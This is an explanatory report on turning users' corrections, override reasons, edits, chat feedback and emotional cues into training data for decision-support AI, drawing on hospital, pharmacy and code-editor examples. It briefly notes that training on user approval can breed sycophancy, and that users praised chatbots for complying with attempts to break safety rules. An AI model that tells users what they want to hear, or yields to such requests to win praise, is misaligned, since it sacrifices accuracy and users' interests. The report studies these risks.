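# Training decision-support AI on users' corrections and emotional cues

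## How a user's reaction becomes training feedback

Decision-support AI gives a recommendation, a ranking or a draft to a person, who then makes the decision. Radiologists, pharmacists, nurses and programmers all use such systems. Software can record when they accept, edit or override the output, complain about it, or frown at it, and developers can use these records to train the system. Users' reactions are a natural source of training material because users are often the first to notice where a system goes wrong, but they also react to many things besides the quality of a recommendation.

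In radiology, decision-support software marks areas of a scan that may be abnormal. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about such tools for chest X-rays. The radiologists treated the AI as a second opinion. Several said they read the film, form a preliminary diagnosis, look at the AI's output, then return to the film and compare. A prescription checker runs after the doctor enters an order. It compares the order with the patient's allergies and other medicines and warns of a dangerous combination, and the doctor then cancels the order, changes it or goes ahead. In the code editor Cursor, a feature called Tab predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles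 over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

In the United States, whether advisory medical software is regulated as a device depends partly on whether its users can judge its recommendations independently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but not advisory software that meets the four criteria in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One criterion is that health professionals can review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images fails a different criterion and remains a regulated device. Professionals may not always review the basis of a recommendation, even when they can. One radiologist told Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong that some doctors are afraid to argue with the AI and "accept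 it even when it's wrong". This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Most of the people interviewed, however, thought too little trust was the more common problem.

### A nurse changes a rating

An invented example shows what a system can record from a user's reaction. A hospital's triage tool, which sorts arriving patients by how soon they need care, rates one patient "urgent" because of a fast pulse. The nurse changes the rating to "routine" and types "ran from the car park, pulse normal after ten minutes' rest" as the reason. The nurse also mutters "not again" in an annoyed voice, which the workstation's dictation microphone picks up.

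*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a real tool that comes close to this, which three American emergency departments adopted between 2021 and 2023. The tool estimates each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and uses those estimates to recommend a triage level from 1 (most acute) to 5. It displays the recommendation with a plain-language explanation, and nurses may assign a different level.

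The nurse's change is an override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The change and the typed reason are both corrections, because a correction can be either a user's change to an output or a statement of what is wrong with it. The annoyed voice is an emotional cue, a sign of the user's feeling. Each of these records has more than one plausible meaning.

| What the hospital could record | What it might mean | What else it might mean |
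|---|---|---|
| The change from "urgent" to "routine" | The tool was wrong | The tool was right and the nurse was wrong, or the nurse knew something that the tool had no data on |
| The typed reason | One fast pulse reading should count for less | The reason holds for this patient only, or the nurse typed something to get past a required box |
| The four seconds before the change | The error was obvious | The nurse had settled on "routine" before looking at the screen |
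| The annoyed voice | The rating was bad | The queue is long, the screen is slow, or a colleague has just interrupted |
| No change to the next patient's rating | The nurse agrees with it | The nurse did not check it |

The log alone is not enough to determine which interpretation is correct, but other records can help. For example, a second, normal pulse measurement in the patient's file would support the typed reason.

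### Kinds of feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a rating or a marked error. Implicit feedback is a judgement that a person or a program infers from what the user does or says while working. The nurse's typed reason is explicit because the nurse wrote it for someone to read. The muttering is implicit because it was addressed to nobody in particular, and the override is implicit because the nurse made it to treat a patient, not to grade the tool. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviews a classification that draws nearly the same line. In that scheme, explicit feedback can be used directly in training, but implicit feedback, such as a facial expression, needs processing first.

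Researchers disagree about whether remarks like "that's wrong", made to a chatbot during a conversation, are explicit or implicit feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, call them explicit because they refer openly to the quality of the answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, call them implicit because they are collected from conversation logs instead of requested from users. The second label better reflects how these remarks differ in practice from requested feedback, because a program has to find them in the conversation and classify them before anyone can train on them.

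Feedback also varies in how much a developer can learn from it. Its polarity is whether it is positive or negative, and its content is what the user says should change. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The polarity is negative because the plot fell short, and the content is the missing label. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, grade negative feedback by content into three levels: the user can state only that the output is wrong, point out the problem, or explain how to fix it. At these levels, the nurse could have typed "wrong rating", "the pulse reading is misleading", or "measure the pulse again after a rest before rating on it".

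A reaction's polarity alone is more informative when the tool has fewer possible outputs. If a tool has two ratings, "wrong" identifies the correct one. On a five-level scale it leaves four candidates, and for a paragraph of text it leaves too many alternatives to list usefully. In the chest X-ray interviews, the AI experts said a correct-or-incorrect mark was insufficient and asked for the type of error, the part of the body and the cause. The radiologists wanted to mark where on the image the error was.

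A user's feedback may apply to everyone who asks the same question or only to that user. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. The objection is sound for that user, but a model shouldn't learn from it to give everyone vegan pasta recipes. When these researchers had a language model sort negative feedback from real English-language chats, it judged that only 47.9% should apply to all users asking the same question. A human reviewer accepted 86.1% of a sample of its judgments. The nurse's note is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be a fact about one breathless patient or a rule about pulse readings.

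### The loop, step by step

Eight steps lie between the tool's rating and a changed tool, and designers have a choice to make at each.

1. Output. The tool shows "urgent". Its designers choose what to show with the rating: nothing, a confidence figure, or reasons that the nurse can dispute.
2. Reaction. The nurse changes the rating, types and mutters. The choice is which reactions the screen allows, and whether the nurse sees the tool's rating before or after forming a view. Many of the radiologists in the Thai interviews wanted to form their own view first.
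3. Capture. The software stores part of what happened. Designers choose which signals to keep and how much context to keep with them. Metz and colleagues tie every measurement to the state of the person (knowledge, tiredness), of the interface (what it displayed and permitted) and of the model at that moment.
4. Interpretation. A rule, a person or another model assigns a meaning to the record. The choice can be as small as a time limit. In the set-up that RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* documents for code suggestions, the software reports a rejection when the programmer has not pressed Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who stops to think counts as one who said no.
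5. Training example. The interpreted record becomes an input joined to a label, a score or a better output. Developers choose the form, which records to leave out, and whether an expert checks the rest.
6. Update. Training changes the model. Developers choose the method, the amount of data to gather first, and how far one batch may move the model.
7. Test. Developers run the new version on cases they have set aside. They choose the cases and decide how large a drop in performance blocks the release.
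8. Release. The new version replaces the old one, and the loop starts again. The choices are how often to do this, for how many users at first, and when to go back to the earlier version.

Cursor takes about five hours to turn user interactions into an updated version of Composer, its model for writing and editing code, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Software on the programmer's machine turns the interactions into signals. The company condenses billions of tokens (fragments of words) from those interactions into scores, calculates new settings for the model, tests the result, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. That pace suits a product whose bad suggestions usually cause only brief irritation. A hospital would have good reason to spend far longer testing each update before release.

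### What an update does

A model can respond to feedback without being updated. If the triage tool reads the nurse's note and lowers this patient's rating, it has adapted its current answer to new information, as a chatbot does when a user rephrases a question. It will still rate the next patient who has run from the car park as "urgent". To change that, developers have to alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine what output it gives for each input. They can do this in several ways, each of which needs a different kind of training example.

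Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of the desired output. The developer pairs the patient's data with "routine", and training adjusts the weights to make "routine" more probable for that input. For longer outputs, the developer first needs a better version to use as the example. Liu and colleagues gave a strong language model the user's request, the original answer and the complaint, and had it write an improved answer that could serve this purpose.

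A preference pair requires only two outputs for the same input, with one marked as better (here, "routine" over "urgent"). A chat can produce such pairs without anyone intending to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that if a user rephrases a question and gets a second answer, the two answers can be paired, with the second marked as preferred on the assumption that it was better. A pair records only that one output is better than the other. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human feedback, that the chosen output is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that both outputs may be wrong.

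Other methods work with a reward, a number that training tries to increase. Jackson and colleagues explain theirs for Tab with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore stay silent whenever it puts the chance of acceptance below a quarter. The designers chose that threshold when they chose the two numbers.

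Most outputs draw no reaction and so have no reward. Developers can estimate the missing rewards with a reward model, a second model trained to predict the feedback that an output would receive. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built one for Meta's chatbot, where users can react to a message with a heart but do so only about 0.1% of the time. Their reward model estimates the probability that an answer would receive a heart. They trained it on yes-or-no records of whether answers received one, but developers can also train a reward model on preference pairs, in which people chose one output over another. In the usual formula for pairs, the predicted probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r*A and *r*B are the model's scores for the two. Equal scores give a probability of one half, which rises towards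 one as A's score increases relative to B's.

Reinforcement learning then uses the rewards to change the policy, which is the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs in each situation. The common family of methods, policy gradient, follows an equation that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes in this form:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(*a* | *s*)

θ stands for the weights, *s* for the situation, *a* for the model's output, and πθ(*a* | *s*) for the probability the policy gave that output. The gradient term, ∇θ log πθ, is the direction in which to move the weights to make the output more probable. Ψ is a score for how well the output did. The weights move in that direction if the score is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Suppose the triage tool gives "urgent" a probability of 70% for patients like the runner, shows "urgent", and receives −1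 when the nurse overrides it. After the update, the probability might be 69%. The nurse's explanation doesn't affect the update, because the method takes in only a single number.

The equation holds only for outputs that the current policy produced. Once the weights change, the old reactions apply to an earlier version of the model, so developers need on-policy data, meaning feedback on outputs from the version they are training. Jackson and colleagues take 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the reactions for the next step. Lambert reports that the term is used more loosely for preference data, where it also covers feedback on a close relative of the current model. A hospital that updated its triage tool once a year from accumulated overrides would be training it partly on mistakes that the latest version no longer made.

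### Paid annotators and a system's own users

The first human feedback used to train language models came from paid annotators. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became widely known with ChatGPT. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between outputs to train a reward model, and then optimise the language model against it. The annotators work from detailed written instructions, and their labour is expensive. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract that cost about $500,000 for weekly deliveries over six weeks.

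Chatbot users give feedback without being hired to do so. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found such feedback in 77 of 223 conversations that they annotated by hand. Han and colleagues describe it as sparse, often limited to a yes or a no, and occasionally adversarial. Users also seldom reward a chatbot for refusing a request, even when it should refuse, and training on their approval can encourage sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Paid annotators instead apply the developer's guidelines, which may have little to do with what users need.

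In decision support, users have a large advantage over annotators because they know the case directly. A nurse may have seen the patient arrive out of breath, while an annotator would see only a pulse reading. But a nurse with other patients waiting has less time than an annotator to judge every example. An AI expert in the chest X-ray interviews objected to adding even one click to a doctor's routine: "if they do the task 100 times, that's 100 extra clicks."

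## Collecting corrections through buttons, edits, overrides and conversation

The data that software stores with a correction limits how developers can use that correction later. A complaint that isn't linked to a case, for instance, can't become a training example. Most measurements of how people use correction tools come from hospitals. Many concern rule-based alerts from before 2025, which follow conditions that staff wrote by hand and don't learn from feedback. These measurements are still useful because they show how busy professionals respond when software prompts them for a reason.

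### Rating buttons

A rating button stores the user's verdict and the time, and takes one click. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022) describe a version with three faces (smiling, neutral and frowning) in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*. Two American health systems, Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, added the faces to alerts in their electronic health records. Clicking a face opened a comment window, and the link included the alert and patient details so the user didn't have to enter them.

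Between January 2019 and June 2022, users clicked to rate only 0.03% of the 21 million alerts that appeared at Mass General Brigham and 0.003% of the 26 million at Vanderbilt. Most of the ratings were frowns (59% and 80%, respectively). The staff who maintained the alerts didn't investigate ratings that came without a comment, because they couldn't tell from a frown alone whether the user objected to the specific alert or to the record system in general.

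The radiologists whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed wanted to mark the software's findings as correct or incorrect, and they called some way of giving feedback a "must-have". The software shows a confidence score and a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the area of the X-ray it flags as suspicious. One of the AI experts warned that a high score doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place. The software can therefore be right that something is abnormal but wrong about where, and a single click on "incorrect" doesn't distinguish that error from a false alarm.

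### Marking the error

A tool can instead let the user mark the error itself. For an image, this takes a few more clicks, and the software stores the marked region and perhaps a type of error chosen from a list. The radiologists considered this especially important for recurring mistakes, such as taking a nipple shadow, a heart-monitor lead or a bone for a sign of disease. A radiologist recognises these at once. Two hundred "incorrect" clicks would only let a developer count the errors, but two hundred marked regions might show that half were on nipple shadows, so the developer could collect more examples of those.

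A marked region doesn't show what caused the software's error. The radiologists also wanted the option to add a brief comment. The study did not test these ideas. The interviews typically lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and the researchers did not show participants a sample interface.

A correction can also replace the software's answer. *Toward a human‐centric co‐design methodology for AI detection of differences* (Heising, Verhaegen and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen for checking radiotherapy, on which AI names the type of error in a treatment session. A medical physicist who disagrees can enter the right type, and the software saves it in a database for regular retraining. This gives the developer a complete label, whereas a region marked "wrong" still needs someone to say what is there. The label doesn't record how the physicist knew the right type. The screen was a simulation that four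 users tried, so it yielded no real corrections to learn from.

### Editing a draft

When the AI's output is text, the user's edits are corrections. The software stores the draft and the final version, so the user does no work beyond fixing the text. Comparing the two versions shows what the user changed, but not why, or whether the user read the unchanged parts.

Many edits are unrelated to accuracy. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that Amazon Pharmacy tested in its daily operations. A pharmacy technician turns a doctor's instructions into a standard direction, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily", and a pharmacist then checks it. MEDIC suggests wording that the technician can adopt, edit or decline. The technicians' edits ranged from major revisions to small changes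 in style and formatting.

The number of words changed is a poor measure of an edit's importance. Pais and colleagues give the example of methotrexate, a drug that can kill the patient if "once weekly" is written as "once daily". A technician can fix that error by changing one word, but may change ten just to put phrases in a preferred order. Standard text-similarity scores have the same weakness, and can be high for a direction that has "every 12 hours" where the doctor meant "every 4 hours".

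Developers can compare the meaning of two texts instead. To catch technicians' slips, MEDIC splits the doctor's direction and the technician's version into parts (verb, dose, route, frequency and additional information) and flags any part that differs. It flagged 95.1% of 795 past errors, although its performance in live use was different. The same comparison could sort the technicians' edits, so that a changed dose counts as a correction but a changed word order doesn't.

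A log of final versions also misses some corrections. MEDIC's warnings appear while the technician is typing, so the technician may fix a dose before finishing the line. Pais and colleagues found these changes hard to track, so they tested the warnings on old cases.

### Overriding with a reason code

For an override, the software stores the recommendation and what the person did instead. Many systems add a reason code, which the user picks from a menu in a click or two. The code is useful because people override for reasons that call for different responses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies of prescribing alerts, lists common reasons:

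- "Clinically irrelevant" is a complaint about the alert.
- "Allergy information inaccurate in patient's records" points to the data that the alert relied on.
- A doctor who answers that the patient has tolerated the drugs before is making an exception for one patient.
- A doctor who chooses "will monitor as recommended" accepts the warning and prescribes the drug anyway.

Of the four, only the complaint about relevance is direct evidence against the alert's rule. Treating all four as errors in training would teach the system to withhold good warnings.

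Some menus have no option for saying that a recommendation is wrong. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports on an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode the alert 59.6% of the 1,243 times it appeared. They could answer that they would repeat the measurement, order a different dose, talk to the patient or review the chart, or choose "other". Users who disagreed with the recommendation had to write a comment to say so.

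Even experts may be unable to judge an override if the user gave no reason for it. The reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined a system that didn't ask for reasons, and added a "nondecidable" category for such cases.

#### How often people give a reason

The largest count comes from *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022), which examined 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh from June 2015 to December 2017. The doctors had to pick an entry from a menu, but about four-fifths of the entries they picked gave no reason for the override. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override", which only restates that an override took place, for another 43.4%.

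After the menu, the software asked doctors for an explanation in free text. They typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of what they typed was nonsense, such as "CCCC". *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that physicians at a single hospital used the codes better but still rarely wrote free text. They selected no reason for 13% of 6,551 overrides and wrote free text for 0.6%.

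#### How accurate the reasons are

Users who are required to enter a code may still enter one that isn't true. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug interaction warnings in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where prescribers had to choose a code before they could continue. The researchers judged whether 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often were appropriate, then read the patients' records to see whether the prescribers had done what they said.

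Prescribers chose "will monitor as recommended" for 121 of the appropriate overrides, but the records showed the monitoring in only 43 (35.5%). Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. When they chose "patient has already tolerated combination", enough time had passed for this to be true in 81% of cases.

The two less reliable codes are promises, while the third is a statement about the past. A prescriber may fail to keep an honest promise, for example if the patient never comes back for the test. A promise is still a poor training label, because it records what the prescriber intended when they most wanted to get past the warning. The researchers chose the prescribers who overrode warnings most often, so the figures may be worse than they would be for typical prescribers.

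### Free-text comments

A comment box stores whatever the user chooses to write. Typing takes longer than clicking, but at the two American health systems that Rubins and colleagues studied, users left far more comments when overriding alerts than ratings on the faces. They commented on 1.8% of alerts at Mass General Brigham and 0.9% at Vanderbilt. Rubins and colleagues suggest that the comment box fit more naturally into the work because the user was already dealing with the alert.

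A single comment can reveal a fault. One alert warned anaesthetists that a heart surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, a type of heart drug. A user wrote that the patient had "already received beta blocker". Staff found that the alert's list of beta blockers left out carvedilol, which this patient had taken twice. After they added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

Other comments need more interpretation. Rubins and colleagues classified a random sample of 200 comments, half from the faces and half from overrides. In 19%, the user said the alert had appeared when it shouldn't have, and in 14%, that it had gone to the wrong person. But 22% gave a reason that applied to one patient, 10% answered the alert ("Will send text"), and 8% expressed frustration with alerts in general.

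Users can also be wrong about what needs fixing. When one of the health systems introduced alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, users kept objecting that their patients weren't septic. The staff decided that the main problem was the display, which didn't explain why the alert had appeared, so they rewrote the text to show the patient's risk factors and test results. The alerts appeared as often as before, but clinicians seemed to like them better. If the staff had used the complaints as training labels, the system would have learned to warn about fewer patients.

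Some comments weren't feedback. Clinicians wrote notes in the comment box such as "implant is MRI compatible", apparently expecting the scanning staff to read them, but the software didn't pass them on. Others typed their passwords by mistake, and the hospital had to add a filter to remove them. A company that trains a language model on raw comments would need the same filter, or the model might memorise a password.

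Even so, override comments can reveal many broken alerts. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) used them to find malfunctions in 26% of the active rules in their system, which they consider a lower bound. They suggest that organisations with few staff search the comments for words from a list of irritable expressions and read only the matches.

### Later behaviour and MEDIC's review queue

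Software can also collect feedback after the decision. A code editor, for example, can check an hour later whether an accepted suggestion is still in the file. This takes no effort from the user and detects suggestions that people accept and then delete, which a record of acceptances alone would miss. But programmers may delete good code because they dropped a feature, or keep code containing a mistake that nobody has noticed.

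Later events can also change the meaning of an override. TechTarget reports that a nurse at UMass Memorial Health disagreed with an AI triage tool about how severe a patient's condition was. About 20 minutes later, the patient had a seizure, and the nurse concluded that the tool had been right. A log that ended at the override would have recorded an error by the tool. This is one anecdote, from someone explaining how the nurses came to accept the tool, and a seizure may be hard for anyone to foresee. Still, it shows why an override needs a follow-up before it is used as a training label.

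The pharmacy system MEDIC combines edits and later behaviour. During its trial, the software sent a prescription to a review queue in any of three situations:

1. The technician declined MEDIC's suggestion.
2. The technician adopted the suggestion but made substantial edits.
3. The technician adopted the suggestion, and the pharmacist later sent the direction back because of an error. Pharmacies call this a near-miss, since someone catches the error before it reaches the patient.

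In the third situation, the technician's approval was a mistake, and no signal from the technician would have revealed it.

Quality specialists, who are pharmacy technicians with extra training in medication errors, periodically helped review the queue. They saw the output of each of MEDIC's stages and the final suggestion. In the first stage, hand-written rules clean up the doctor's text. In the second, a small language model picks out the dose, frequency and other parts. In the third, the software assembles the direction and checks it against a database of medicines. A wrong dose could come from any of these stages, and retraining the model won't fix one caused by a wrong database entry.

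The specialists' findings led to changes in the database or in the labelled examples and word lists from which the developers produce training data. The developers then retrained the model that picks out the parts. A technician's edit never became a training label directly, because someone with more expertise first decided whether MEDIC had made a mistake and where. This protects the model from technicians' errors and stylistic habits, but it takes specialists' time and slows updates. Wrong suggestions that both the technician and the pharmacist let through still never reach the queue.

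During the trial, near-misses related to directions fell by 33%, technicians' adoption of suggestions rose by 28.5%, and their edits to adopted suggestions fell by 44.3%. Pais and colleagues compared the periods before and after MEDIC replaced an older system, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the queue. They describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as promising but had not yet explored it.

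### Finding corrections in conversation logs

Chatbot users can type a correction as their next message, with no special form or extra effort. The software stores these corrections with the rest of the conversation, where they are hard to find. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort them into five categories, and found 101 cases when they annotated real conversations by hand. The examples below come from the instructions they gave a language model to search for more.

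| Category | Example | Cases | What it suggests about the previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | It missed what the user meant |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 | It was on the right track but incomplete or doubtful |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No. I wanted you to..." | 18 | It was wrong, and the user says how |
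| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "You're wrong" | 13 | It was wrong in some way |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 | It was good |

The examples for rephrasing and for pointing out an error with a correction are almost the same. They differ in whether the user restates the request or refers to the mistake, and a reader needs the earlier messages to tell which the user did.

Complaints far outnumber praise because, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out, a user who corrects the model may get a better answer, while thanking it has little practical use.

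The scheme has no category for a user who overlooks or ignores an error and carries on, though this happens often. In a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, earlier researchers had marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler scheme. It divides users' next messages into refinements, which try to fix the answer and count as negative, and follow-ups, which count as positive because the user seems to have reached their goal. But this scheme would also count a user as satisfied if they believed a wrong answer and moved on to the next question.

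#### How well people agree

Human annotators agree fairly well on what counts as feedback. When a second person re-annotated part of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, Cohen's kappa for whether a message contained feedback was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Liu and colleagues set a harder task by labelling every user message after the first, including those without feedback, in 109 public conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. Two of the researchers labelled the same half, roughly, of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither. They agreed less, with a kappa of 0.60, when they also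 had to choose among four kinds of negative feedback.

#### How well programs find feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Mixtral, an open language model, search for feedback in the conversations they had annotated by hand. It flagged 134 pieces of feedback, and 58 matched the human annotations, which is 43% of what Mixtral flagged and 58% of what the annotators had found. It chose the right category for only 38 of those 58. But it never labeled praise as a complaint or a complaint as praise, and some of its apparent mistakes were debatable. For instance, after the chatbot had described how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, and the human annotator labeled it a new question.

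The researchers then ran the program on a million conversations and obtained about 174,000 pieces of feedback. If the program was as accurate there as in the test, a human annotator would reject more than half of them.

Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples and tested it with GPT-4o-mini on two kinds of text. These were short excerpts that each ended in a message containing feedback, and full conversations in which the model had to label every message.

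| What the program had to decide | Accuracy on short excerpts | Accuracy on full conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or no feedback | 81.1% | 41.6% |
| Positive, negative or no feedback | 60.2% | 55.4% |
| One of six categories, including no feedback | 47.4% | 49.0% |

In full conversations, the program found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback. The researchers counted feedback in about four-fifths of the later messages, so labelling every message as feedback would have worked better.

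The figures for full conversations are also hard to reconcile. A program that correctly labels a message as negative has also recognised the message as feedback, so the first row should be at least as high as the second. The program may have produced new labels for each task. The results are good evidence that the detection was unreliable, but small differences between them mean little.

Both tests used small models that are now far behind the best. The instructions were also part of the problem, since the new prompt raised the same model's accuracy on the yes-or-no task in full conversations from 31.5% to 41.6%. A current model may well do better, but human annotators would still disagree about how to categorize some messages, and some feedback would still not concern the latest answer. Liu and colleagues assumed that feedback always concerns the latest answer, but note that a user may be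 returning to an earlier one. They got mixed results when they trained models on the feedback they had found.

#### What users praise

Even perfectly detected praise would not show whether the model's response was good. Liu and colleagues compared requests that led to praise with randomly chosen ones, using 1,000 of each from both collections. The requests that led to praise scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of offensive language. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. In the LMSYS collection, many of these requests were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

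Praise seems more informative in WildChat, where the requests that led to it had the highest average quality of any group. This may mean that users were thanking the model for good answers to demanding questions. People went to LMSYS to test chatbots and to WildChat for everyday tasks, so the same "great job" may deserve more weight in WildChat. Complaints were less affected by refusals. Models refused fewer than 3% of requests in every group, at about the same rate whether users had complained, praised or done neither.

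### Design trade-offs

The first choice is how much effort to ask of users. The AI expert who warned about 100 extra clicks still wanted feedback every time clinicians used the system. The radiologists averaged about 31 chest X-rays a day. If marking an error and its location took 15 seconds, spending that long on feedback for every film would take nearly eight minutes a day. Marking only the errors would take less than a minute a day if the software was wrong on one film in ten.

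If a system asks users only about errors, its developer has to count silence as agreement, even though some of the silent users never checked. A designer could reduce that problem by also asking for a full judgement on a small random sample of cases. Putting the request where the user is already working also helps. At Mass General Brigham, users left about 65 override comments for every rating on the faces. Nearly 36,000 people wrote override comments, while only 1,128 wrote a comment through the faces, so the choice of method also affects whose opinions the developer hears.

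The second choice is when to ask. An immediate request reaches users while the details are fresh, and it can expose a serious fault quickly. Staff at one of the hospitals mistakenly released a test version of an alert about a group of antidepressants that can interact with anaesthetics, and it appeared for every adult patient. Frowning faces with comments began to arrive within minutes of the clinics opening, and the hospital fixed the alert within four hours. By then it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with an average of 1.5 a day since. The override comments would not have reached the staff until the following day.

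Training data rarely needs that speed, and some of the most useful facts emerge only after the user decides. At the time of an override, nobody knows whether the doctor will order the promised test or the pharmacist will send the direction back. It makes sense to ask for the user's reason immediately and add the outcome to the same record later.

The third choice is between fixed categories and free text. A program can count fixed categories and pass them to training without interpretation, but they cover only what the designers thought of. At one small hospital, an alert kept asking doctors to assign patients to a "primary team", although the hospital didn't use such teams. The staff learned of the problem from a user's feedback, and a menu designed elsewhere would be unlikely to include that reason. Free text can capture such reasons, but someone has to read it. The team at Mass General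 Brigham spends about an hour each working day on override comments, and up to another half hour on cases that need a closer look.

A short menu with an optional comment box is a reasonable compromise if the menu has separate entries for a wrong recommendation, wrong data, an exception for one patient, and a warning that the user accepts but won't follow. The menu should omit entries like "physician approved override", which let people answer without giving a reason. Designers can add an entry when the same explanation keeps appearing under "other".

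Some questions don't need to go to the user because existing records may contain the answer. In the drug interaction warnings that Slight and colleagues studied, prescribers chose "other" as their reason and left the explanation blank 80 times. The researchers found a possible reason in the patients' notes in 70 of those cases.

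## Inferring emotion from words, voice and face

Emotional cues take users no extra time, unlike even a one-click correction, because users swear, sigh or frown anyway. Software first has to label these cues, and the labels tend to match an observer's judgment of the user's emotions better than the user's own report.

A label can be a category or a score. The usual categories are the psychologist Paul Ekman's six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Scores usually cover valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of excitement and relaxation, which are both pleasant but differ in arousal. The triage nurse's muttered "not again" might be labelled as anger, or as low valence with fairly high arousal.

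### From words to a label

The simplest method is a fixed list of words and phrases. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, has one. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of the product's code, which a spokesperson called a packaging mistake caused by human error, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that developers who read the code found a pattern that searches users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks". When a message matches, the software logs that the user was negative.

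Alex Kim, an independent developer who published the analysis *The Claude Code Source Leak* on 31 March, told Scientific American that Claude Code's frustration signal doesn't change the model's replies. Kim called it "just a product health metric", which shows whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next. Matching patterns in users' messages costs almost nothing, while having a language model judge every message would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. Tangermann reports in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that Anthropic puts the signal on a dashboard to see whether people are having a good experience. Neither Kim nor Cherny described it as a training signal.

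A fixed pattern would wrongly flag "this sucks" from a programmer complaining about their own old code, and it would miss "I've now asked for this three times". These mistakes matter little on a dashboard if they are about equally common in every release, because a jump in the total still suggests that something has changed. But each mistake also puts the wrong label on a single reply, so a pattern that works as a dashboard measure could be a poor source of training data.

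A classifier learns from messages that people have labelled. A neural network converts the text into a list of numbers, and its final layer turns those numbers into a category or a score. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to the annotators' labels. A classifier can recognise complaints that contain no listed word, but it also learns the annotators' misreadings.

A developer can also use a language model to identify emotions. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 22 to 90 talked to a humanoid robot. After every three turns, the system sent the conversation to GPT-4 with an instruction to analyse the user's responses and name the most notable emotion. This method needs no labelled examples, and the model can take earlier turns into account.

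### From voice to a label

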